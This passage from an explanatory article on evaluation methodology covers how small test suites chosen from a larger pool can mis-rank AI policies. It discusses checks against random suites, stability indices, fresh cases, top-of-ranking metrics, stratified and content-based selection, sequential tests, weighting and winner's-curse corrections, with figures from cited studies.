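Resampling the pool and picking the suite again is a stronger test, but it requires results on the whole pool. Gusev and Zaytsev drew 200 smaller pools, each with 80% of the datasets, and applied every selection method to each pool. They then compared the ranking on each suite with the ranking on all the datasets. The table shows how many datasets a typical method needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90.

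| Field | Average over the 200 pools | Lower end of the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Time series classification | 5 | 11 |
| Text embeddings | 5.5 | 12 |
| Recommender systems | 15 | more than 20 |

(Text embeddings are numerical representations of a text's meaning.) A developer picks one suite and must rely on it, so the right-hand column is the safer guide. Even its figures may be optimistic, because two of the smaller pools share 80% of their datasets on average. This overlap also means that p-values such as 10⁻²⁹ in the study greatly overstate the evidence. Gusev and Zaytsev did not count how often the winner changed, though they could have done so from the same 200 trials.

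### Comparison with random suites

A suite picked by an algorithm should at least have a lower error than randomly drawn suites of the same size. Comparing it with one random suite is not enough to show this, because that suite may be unusually good or bad. The developer should draw several hundred random suites, measure their errors on the same held-out policies, and see where the chosen suite's error ranks among them.

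Ayyad and colleagues compared their typical suites with 500 balanced random suites for each pool. When the suites contained 10% of the tasks, the typical suite's error was below the middle 95% of the random suites' errors in 20.4% of the pools for new models and 30.7% for new frameworks. It was above that range in 1.9% and 0.6%. A fixed suite picked without useful information would fall below the range in about 2.5% of the pools and above it in about 2.5%. The agents' recorded behaviour therefore helps, but in roughly 70% to 80% of the pools the typical suite's error was within that range.

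They also tried a fixed rule that ignores this behaviour and picks the tasks whose past results varied least. With 20% or 30% of the tasks, its average error was 19% to 90% larger than that of random draws from the same groups. A fixed rule removes the chance variation of random draws, but it can add a bias that is worse.

The error that 95% of suites stay below is a better basis for comparison than the worst draw, because the worst draw gets worse as researchers make more draws. In one case, an agent using the model Kimi K2 passed all 12 tasks in a balanced random suite but only 43% of the pool. If we ignore the balancing, this happens about once in 25,000 draws, so a few such suites are almost certain to turn up in 500 draws for each of 1,000 pools.

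Comparing a chosen suite with random suites can also reveal a selection rule that relies on irrelevant properties. Gusev and Zaytsev simulated 112 datasets and 35 models and picked datasets with very different descriptions. When the descriptions reflected what makes models succeed, the average error in a model's rank was 1.1 places, compared with 2.1 for random suites. When the descriptions were mostly noise, the error was 2.1 places, compared with 2.2 for random suites.

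For policies with results on every case, the developer can also count how often each one wins across the possible suites. In the six-case matrix, C wins 30% of the two-case suites when ties are broken at random, so its win on {3, 5} is not the usual result. But if the pool itself is biased, for example because a filter kept only the cases a certain model failed, suites drawn at random from it will share that bias.

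### Whether the same cases return

A developer can also repeat the selection with different tuning policies and see how many of the same cases return. Bowyer and colleagues measure this with an index that Nogueira and colleagues introduced in 2018. For suites of k cases from a pool of N, it is equal to

(average number of cases that two suites share − k²/N) / (k − k²/N).

Two random suites of k cases from a pool of N share k²/N cases on average. The index subtracts this overlap, so it is about 0 for random choice and 1 if the method picks the same suite every time. For example, random suites of 50 tasks from a pool of 295 share 8.5 tasks on average. If a method's suites share 30, its index is (30 − 8.5) / (50 − 8.5), or 0.52.

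mRMR, which picks cases that are informative but not redundant, had a higher index than all its serious competitors. Anchor Points was less stable, and on the science questions of ARC-Challenge this had visible consequences. Different splits of the models led to very different suites, and the predicted scores of the tuning models fell into two separate patterns.

Instability in the chosen cases can also be harmless. Cases 1 and 2 in the six-case matrix have identical results, so a method that alternates between {1, 6} and {2, 6} changes half the suite without changing any of the three scores. A stability check is therefore more useful if it tracks whether the winner changes as well as the cases.

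A high index doesn't guarantee a fair suite. A developer who always takes the first 50 cases in the file gets an index of 1, and so does one who always keeps the cases that a particular model failed. mRMR's suites are also stable, but they misjudge the strongest and weakest models.

The repetitions also have to use different data. Ayyad and colleagues' rule has no random step, so rerunning it on the same data always returns the same suite. Leaving out a whole family of policies is a harder test because it shows whether the choice depended on that family.

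### Fresh cases

The developer can check the winner by running only the finalists on fresh cases, either drawn at random from the unused part of the pool or written in the same way as the originals. A lead that came from cases that happened to favor the winner, repeated use of the suite or patches for particular cases should shrink or disappear.

The number of cases depends on how often two policies disagree. Let q be the share of cases on which they give different results and d the true difference between their pass rates. If both run the same n cases, each case adds 1, 0 or −1 to the leader's margin. The standard error of the measured difference is √((q − d²)/n), and it is half of d when

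n = 4(q − d²) / d².

With 20% disagreement and a 5-point difference, this is 4 × 0.1975 / 0.0025 = 316, or about 320 cases. A disagreement of 20% is realistic for coding agents. In Ayyad and colleagues' study, pairs of the six OpenHands runs disagree on 21% of the tasks on average. Part of this disagreement comes from newer models passing tasks that older ones failed, so two candidates of similar strength may disagree less.

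| True difference | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 | 76 | 116 |
| 5 points | 156 | 316 | 476 |
| 2 points | 996 | 1,996 | 2,996 |

These numbers are a minimum. If the true lead is exactly 5 points, the lead measured on 316 cases will be less than two standard errors about half the time. The developer needs about 640 cases for an 80% chance of reaching two standard errors. With 64 items, as in Hu and Tang's check of rewritten instructions, two standard errors are about 11 points.

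Both policies should run the same cases. If each had its own sample and passed about 60% of the cases, they would need about 770 each for a 5-point difference to equal two standard errors. A small pool reduces the number needed. If the pool has 500 cases, about 190 are enough, because the sample then includes much of the pool the developer wants to know about.

Fresh cases can't reveal faults that they share with the old ones. If the scoring program accepts wrong answers, it will probably accept them on the new cases too, and if the pool doesn't resemble real use, fresh cases drawn from it won't either. The cases are also fresh for only one decision. If the developer uses them to choose among five finalists, the winner's score on them will again tend to be too high because of the winner's curse.

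### Looking at the top of the ranking

Many of these checks produce a ranking on the suite and a ranking on the full test, and researchers usually summarise their agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. For K policies without ties, it is

1 − 6ΣD² / (K(K² − 1)),

where D is the difference between a policy's places in the two rankings. First place gets no extra weight.

With 20 policies, the denominator is 7,980. If the suite moves the fifth-best policy to first place and leaves the rest in order, ΣD² is 4² + 4 × 1² = 20, and the correlation is still 0.985. Even if the eighth-best policy comes first, the correlation can be 0.958, which would pass a threshold of 0.95. A suite that completely reverses the top five but ranks the other 15 correctly scores 0.97. Adding weak policies that any suite would rank low raises the correlation further without making the choice of the top policy more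 reliable.

Gusev and Zaytsev also report two measures that focus on the top of the ranking. NDCG@5 is higher when good models are placed among the first five, and higher places count more. Reciprocal rank, in its usual form, is 1 if the truly best model comes first on the suite, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table shows their results for 31 text-embedding models on 57 tasks, averaged over suites of 2 to 20 tasks.

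| How the tasks were picked | Rank correlation | NDCG@5 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.93 | 0.989 | 0.64 |
| Far apart (farthest-first) | 0.96 | 0.994 | 0.44 |
| One from each cluster | 0.94 | 0.995 | 0.69 |

Farthest-first selection, which keeps adding the task least like those already in the suite, had the highest rank correlation but was clearly worse than random selection at putting the best model first. The method favours unusual tasks, and the best all-round model may be less dominant on those. NDCG@5 does not reveal the problem, since all three values are close to 1. A developer who compared the methods only by rank correlation would have chosen the one most likely to miss the best model.

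Reciprocal rank can be too strict, because it penalises a swap between two models that are practically equal. Selection loss avoids this and is easy to calculate wherever full results exist, including for held-out policies and random suites. In the six-case matrix, a random two-case suite picks B or C with probability 8/15, and either choice has a selection loss of 1/6, so the average loss is about 9 percentage points.

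## How to limit the effect

A developer can limit the effect by changing how they pick cases, choose the policy, report its score, or reuse the suite. The simplest change is to pick the cases at random. This requires no result matrix and favours no policy on average, but with 50 cases and a pass rate of 60%, the standard error of the measured pass rate is almost 7 percentage points.

Stratified sampling reduces this error. The developer sorts the pool into groups and draws randomly from each in proportion to its size. Suppose a policy passes 90% of an easy half of the pool and 30% of a hard half. With 25 random cases from each half, the standard error is 5.5 points. Plain random sampling would need 80 cases instead of 50 to match that. Every case still has the same chance of entering the suite, so a poor grouping helps little but adds no bias. In Ayyad and colleagues' study, balanced suites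 of coding tasks, grouped by past results, had smaller errors than plain random suites.

### Picking cases by their content

Grouping by past results requires past results, which a new or private pool doesn't have. Three recent methods use only what the cases contain.

Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, represent the meaning of each benchmark prompt and its reference answer as a list of numbers, then measure the similarity between every pair of prompts. To score a suite, they take each benchmark prompt's similarity to its closest match in the suite and add these similarities together. Their algorithm starts with an empty suite and repeatedly adds the prompt that raises the sum most. This reaches at least 63% of the highest possible sum.

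The method was tested on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks, with 18 models. When it selected 80 prompts, the error in a model's overall score averaged 5.0% of that score, compared with 8.4% for random selection. With 200 prompts, the errors were 5.3% and 7.9%. Picking the 80 hardest prompts gave an error of 69%. When the same algorithm used similarities learned from model results instead of text, its error with 80 prompts was 14.1%, worse than random selection. Eighteen models were probably too few to learn from, because the learned similarities changed considerably with the set of models.

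The method still uses some past results. One setting, which controls how many similarities the algorithm takes into account, was tuned on the scores of twelve models before the method was tested on the other six. The algorithm also treats prompts from different benchmarks as unrelated, which spreads the suite over the benchmarks much as stratified sampling would. This may explain part of the method's advantage over random selection, although a version without that rule also beat random selection comfortably.

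*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) has a language model rate how much each case requires each of 16 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning. It groups cases with similar ratings, keeps the most central case of each group, and uses the ratings to help predict the full score. *CoT-Core* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write out its reasoning for every question and groups the questions by that text. The table shows the average score errors, in points, on models not used in the selection.

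| Method and pool | Share of the pool | Random cases | Cases picked by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales++, six older benchmarks | 0.25% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Scales++, six older benchmarks | 2% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Scales++, Humanity's Last Exam | 1% | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Scales++, Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| CoT-Core, GPQA | 5% | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| CoT-Core, GPQA | 20% | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| CoT-Core, GSM8K | 5% | 3.8 | 3.3 |
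| CoT-Core, GSM8K | 20% | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Scales++ has an advantage over random choice for very small suites, but the advantage mostly disappears for larger ones. It also needs 16 ratings for each question, or about 459,000 model calls for the 28,659 questions in the six older benchmarks. Doubling a random suite from 72 to 143 questions lowers its error from 4.2 to 2.7 points, which is better than Scales++ achieves with 72. The calls used for ratings would be enough to run the additional questions on over 6,000 candidate models. The ratings are much easier to justify for agents, because one run of a long task can take far more computation than 16 short ratings. Bean and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation, in which a small network predicts the ratings for all the questions in under 20 minutes.

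Like the method of Gusev and Zaytsev, choosing tasks by content can't fit a suite to the tuning policies' past results, but it can still favour some policies. Suppose 30 of the 100 spreadsheet tasks in a group involve a chart, and the most typical task does not. If the developer always keeps the most typical task, a policy that passes it but can't read charts gets full marks for all 100. Drawing at random within each group makes the error average out.

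### Testing the leaders on other cases

Running 40 policies on 1,000 cases takes 40,000 runs. If the developer screens all 40 on 100 cases and tests only the top five on the other 900, the total is 4,000 + 4,500 = 8,500 runs, about a fifth as many. Most of those runs go to policies that have a chance of being the best.

Screening can remove the best policy. Suppose one policy truly passes 65% of a very large pool, the other 39 pass 60%, and any two disagree on 30% of cases. The table gives the approximate chance that the best policy misses the final.

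| Screening | Final | Runs | Best policy misses the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases | top 5 on 900 others | 8,500 | 46% |
| 200 cases | top 5 on 800 others | 12,000 | 27% |
| 100 cases | top 10 on 900 others | 13,000 | 28% |

If all 40 policies ran all 1,000 cases, a developer would fail to pick the best one only about 4% of the time. Screening is hard here because any of the 39 other policies could score well by chance. If the best policy led by 10 points instead of 5, it would miss the final round only about 9% of the time, even in the design with the fewest runs. If it reaches the final round, 900 cases are nearly always enough to identify it, so a developer who can do extra runs should use them for screening.

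The winner's curse also affects the final round. If the five finalists are equally good, the winner's score on the 900 cases is about 1.5 points too high on average. If all 40 policies were equally good, the best score on the 100 screening cases would be more than 8 points too high on average. The developer should leave the screening results out of the final score, because the finalists were selected for doing well on them.

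### Stopping early

In robotics, a person often has to reset the scene after every trial, so developers want to stop as soon as one policy is clearly better. But repeating an ordinary significance test as results come in makes a false positive more likely. If two policies are equally good and a developer runs a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant result, they will wrongly find a difference about 19% of the time.

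A sequential test stays valid however often the developer checks the results. One simple version of the test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s works like a bet that policy A is better than policy B. Both policies attempt the same tasks in random order. The developer starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.4 whenever only A succeeds, and multiplies it by 0.6 whenever only B succeeds. If both succeed or both fail, the stake stays the same. If the policies are equally good, the two factors are equally likely and average 1, so the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore stop and choose A if the stake reaches 20.

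Nine tasks that only A passes, with none that only B passes, are enough to reach the target of 20, since 1.4⁹ is 20.7. If A wins 90% of the tasks on which the policies differ, the test needs about 12 such tasks on average. If A wins 70%, it needs nearly 40. So the test needs fewer tasks mainly when one policy is clearly better. A developer who compares A with four rivals should raise the target from 20 to 80 to keep the total chance of a false win below 1 in 20.

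### Choosing the next trial

A developer can also use earlier results to decide what to run next. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, train a small network to predict the results of every policy on every task. Part of its input is the wording of the task, because a robot that can pick up an apple can probably pick up an orange. To choose the next experiment, they run several slightly altered copies of the network and look for pairs of policy and task on which the copies' predictions disagree. They also allow for the work of setting up a different task by ranking experiments by

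expected information / (λ × switching cost + 1).

With λ = 1, an experiment worth 0.5 on the current task ranks above one worth 0.8 that needs a change with a penalty of 1, because the second scores 0.4.

They replayed existing results from real and simulated robots, with 4 to 11 policies and 29 to 81 tasks. Their method often estimated the average results with less effort than choosing trials at random. It was only marginally better at estimating the full distribution of results, which matters if a developer wants to know how often a robot fails badly. They left to future work the question of whether it finds the best policy sooner. A policy in last place may have very uncertain results, so testing it can be the most informative trial overall but useless for choosing the best policy.

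*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that chooses questions separately for each language model. After every answer, the method updates its estimate of the model's ability to respond safely and asks the question that is most informative at that level. On every benchmark where a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full ranking was attainable, the method reached it with at most a fifth of the questions. On AIR-Bench 2024, it needed about 6 of 5,694. Fixed suites did almost as well there, using up to 99.8% fewer questions than the full benchmark, and they give every model the same questions.

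The correlation was measured on groups of ten held-out models, and in a group that small it can exceed 0.90 even if the method ranks the best model fourth. The method also relies on earlier models' results, so it may misjudge a new kind of model, just as a fixed suite can.

### Weighting cases that had unequal chances

Adaptive testing makes raw scores misleading, because a model that does well gets harder questions. If the developer draws each case with a known probability, they can correct for this by weighting each result by one over its case's probability. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) discusses this method, called inverse probability weighting, for data on past decisions, and the same arithmetic works for test cases.

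Suppose a pool has 80 ordinary cases and 20 hard ones. The developer includes each ordinary case with a probability of 10% and each hard case with a probability of 50%, so the suite has on average 8 ordinary and 10 hard cases. A policy passes 90% of the ordinary cases and 30% of the hard ones, which is 78% of the pool. On the suite it passes on average 7.2 ordinary and 3 hard cases, only 57%. With weights of 10 and 2, the estimate is

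(7.2 × 10 + 3 × 2) / 100 = 78%.

The probability of picking each case may depend on earlier results, as long as the developer fixes it before each draw. It must be above zero for every case. A program that always runs the most informative case never runs some others, and weighting can't recover what those would have shown. One solution is to pick among all cases with equal probability in one trial out of ten. No result then weighs more than ten times as much as it would if every trial were picked that way, although weights that large still make the estimate noisy. Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) reduces the noise by adding predictions from past results.

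### Reporting the winner's score

The cleanest way to avoid a winner's curse in the reported score is to choose the policy on one set of cases and score it on another, but this leaves fewer cases for each step.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, correct the score that the winning policy got on the cases used to choose it. Without a correction, if ten policies are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the winner contains its true value only 78% of the time. For fifty policies, the figure is 28%.

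Their conditional method uses the fact that the winner must have scored higher than the runner-up. The winner's score therefore follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true value at which the winner, given that it won, would have been equally likely to score above or below its observed score. In the next table, the runner-up scored 60% and both scores have a standard error of 5 points, which is roughly what about 100 separate cases for each policy would give.

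| Winner's score | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 75% | 75.0% |
| 65% | 63.4% |
| 61% | about 45% |

A clear winner's score needs no correction. After a near tie, the estimate falls far below the losing policy's score, because such a narrow win carries very little information once the developer conditions on the policy having won. The 45% is not a good guess at the winner's true value.

Andrews and colleagues therefore consider a second approach for cases where the top policies have similar scores. It widens every policy's interval so that all the intervals are likely to contain their true values at once. For ten policies with independent errors, each interval extends 2.8 standard errors either way instead of 1.96, even if one policy is far ahead. A hybrid method combines the two approaches and limits how wide the interval can become.

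The conditional intervals contain the true score 95% of the time whichever policy wins, while the others do so 95% of the time on average over all possible winners. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, favors the conditional guarantee because it applies to the option somebody actually uses, but notes that it can leave almost no statistical power. The scores of low-ranked leaderboard entries also need correcting, because they tend to be too low (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, *Inference for Losers*, 2022).

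None of these corrections finds a better policy. They take the rule for choosing as given and estimate how good its choice is.

### Scores after a search

These formulas assume a fixed list of policies, but a program that rewrites prompts produces its list along the way. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a procedure called SIREN for this situation:

1. The search ends, and the developer freezes a shortlist of prompts.
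2. The developer runs the whole shortlist on cases that the search never used.
3. A program splits these cases into two parts at random. It gives each prompt a weight based on its score on one part, and uses the weights to average the prompts' scores on the other part.
4. The program repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results.

It then calculates a confidence interval that allows for the effect of each case on both the weights and the scores.

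Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions, with eleven models and two methods of searching for prompts. They compared each reported score with a reference value from 100,000 random splits. The best prompt's score on all the cases was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference.

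But the reference uses SIREN's own weights, which are nearly equal in the main experiments. Suppose one prompt passes 40% of cases and four others pass 30%. At the setting used, the best prompt gets a weight of only 22%, so SIREN's reported score is about 32%. That is right for someone who picks a prompt at random with these weights, but too low for a developer who deploys the best one. Part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points therefore comes from the difference between these two ways of choosing a prompt, not from error.

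Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls the weights, would put almost all the weight on the best prompt, but it would make the confidence intervals less reliable when prompts are nearly tied. In a simulation, 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time when the program picked the top prompt, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with the smoother weights. A developer who will deploy a single prompt can measure its performance more directly by testing it on fresh cases.

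### When separate cases are not enough

Bastani and colleagues object that splitting the data doesn't always remove the winner's curse. They look at decisions such as where to settle refugees, for which nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision. Researchers often use a model's predictions in place of those missing outcomes, as did 53 of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from such decisions.

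One constructed example has a single setting that can take any value from 0 to 1. The true result rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 as the setting goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to 0 at a setting of 1. A researcher fits a straight line through the origin. The line is typically off by only about 6 points, but it predicts 99.5 for a setting of 1, so the researcher picks that setting and gets 0. A second set of data doesn't help, because fitting it gives the same line. In a more realistic simulation of refugee placement, where no policy could beat random assignment, the predicted gains were still around 60%.

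This objection doesn't apply to a developer who runs a short list of policies on separate, randomly drawn cases and averages the results, because, as Bastani and colleagues themselves note, such averages are unbiased. It does apply when a formula predicts the results of cases that nobody ran. Suppose that the old policies that passed some short questions also passed long tasks, so the formula predicts the same for new policies. The developer tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest predicted full score, which passes the short questions by a trick that is useless on long tasks. The prediction will be just as inflated with fresh short questions or with a second formula fitted to other old policies, so the developer has to run some of the long tasks.

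A grading model can cause the same problem, because any consistent bias in its grades carries over to fresh cases, so people need to check a random sample of its grades.

### Hiding and replacing cases

Separate cases help only as long as they stay separate. Yao and colleagues used recent benchmarks because earlier research had found questions from older ones in the training data of language models. Hiding the cases makes this less likely, but it also means that outsiders can't look for faulty questions and that someone they trust has to run the policies. Scores can still leak information about hidden cases, so the Ladder also limits what it shows.

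Another option is to hold a large pool of cases in reserve and draw a new suite from it at intervals. This limits how long anyone can adapt to one set of cases, but makes scores harder to compare over time. If a policy passes 60% of a large pool, the difference between its scores on two separate suites of 100 cases has a standard deviation of about 7 points. The developer should therefore run the current policy and the candidates on each new suite, and compare scores only within that suite.

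Reserves run out and tasks go out of date, so the developer eventually needs new cases, which may be easier or harder than the old ones. To estimate the difference, the developer can run a few older policies on both sets. If they average 62% on the old cases and 55% on the new ones, the new set seems to be 7 points harder, and a new policy that scores 66% on it would score about 73% on the old set. This assumes that the change of cases affects all policies equally. If the older policies had memorised some of the old cases, part of the 7-point gap comes from memorisation, and the correction overstates the new policy's score. The older policies must also still be available to run, which a developer can't count on with commercial models.

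The table lists the main failures and the methods that reduce them.

| Failure | Methods that address it | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The suite fits the tuning policies | Random or stratified sampling, selection by content | Larger random error, or a fixed bias from typical cases |
| The suite measures one kind of policy badly | RPOSST | Protects only against kinds that resemble the tuning policies or mixtures of them |
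| New policies are outside the old range | Plain average of random cases, AIPW, new runs on the full pool | More runs |
| The best policy loses by chance | More cases for the leaders, sequential tests | Screening may remove the best policy |
| Adaptive testing gives policies different cases | Weighting by known probabilities | Large weights add noise |
| The winner's score is too high | Separate cases for the report, inference on winners, SIREN | Fewer cases for the choice, wide intervals, or a different target |
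| Predictions or grades are wrong | Real runs on random cases, human checks | Expensive runs and labour |
| A search adapts to the suite's scores | The Ladder, a final check on fresh cases | Weak guarantees for small suites |
| Someone patches a policy for known cases or memorises them | Hidden, rotated or new cases | Less outside scrutiny, scores harder to compare over time |
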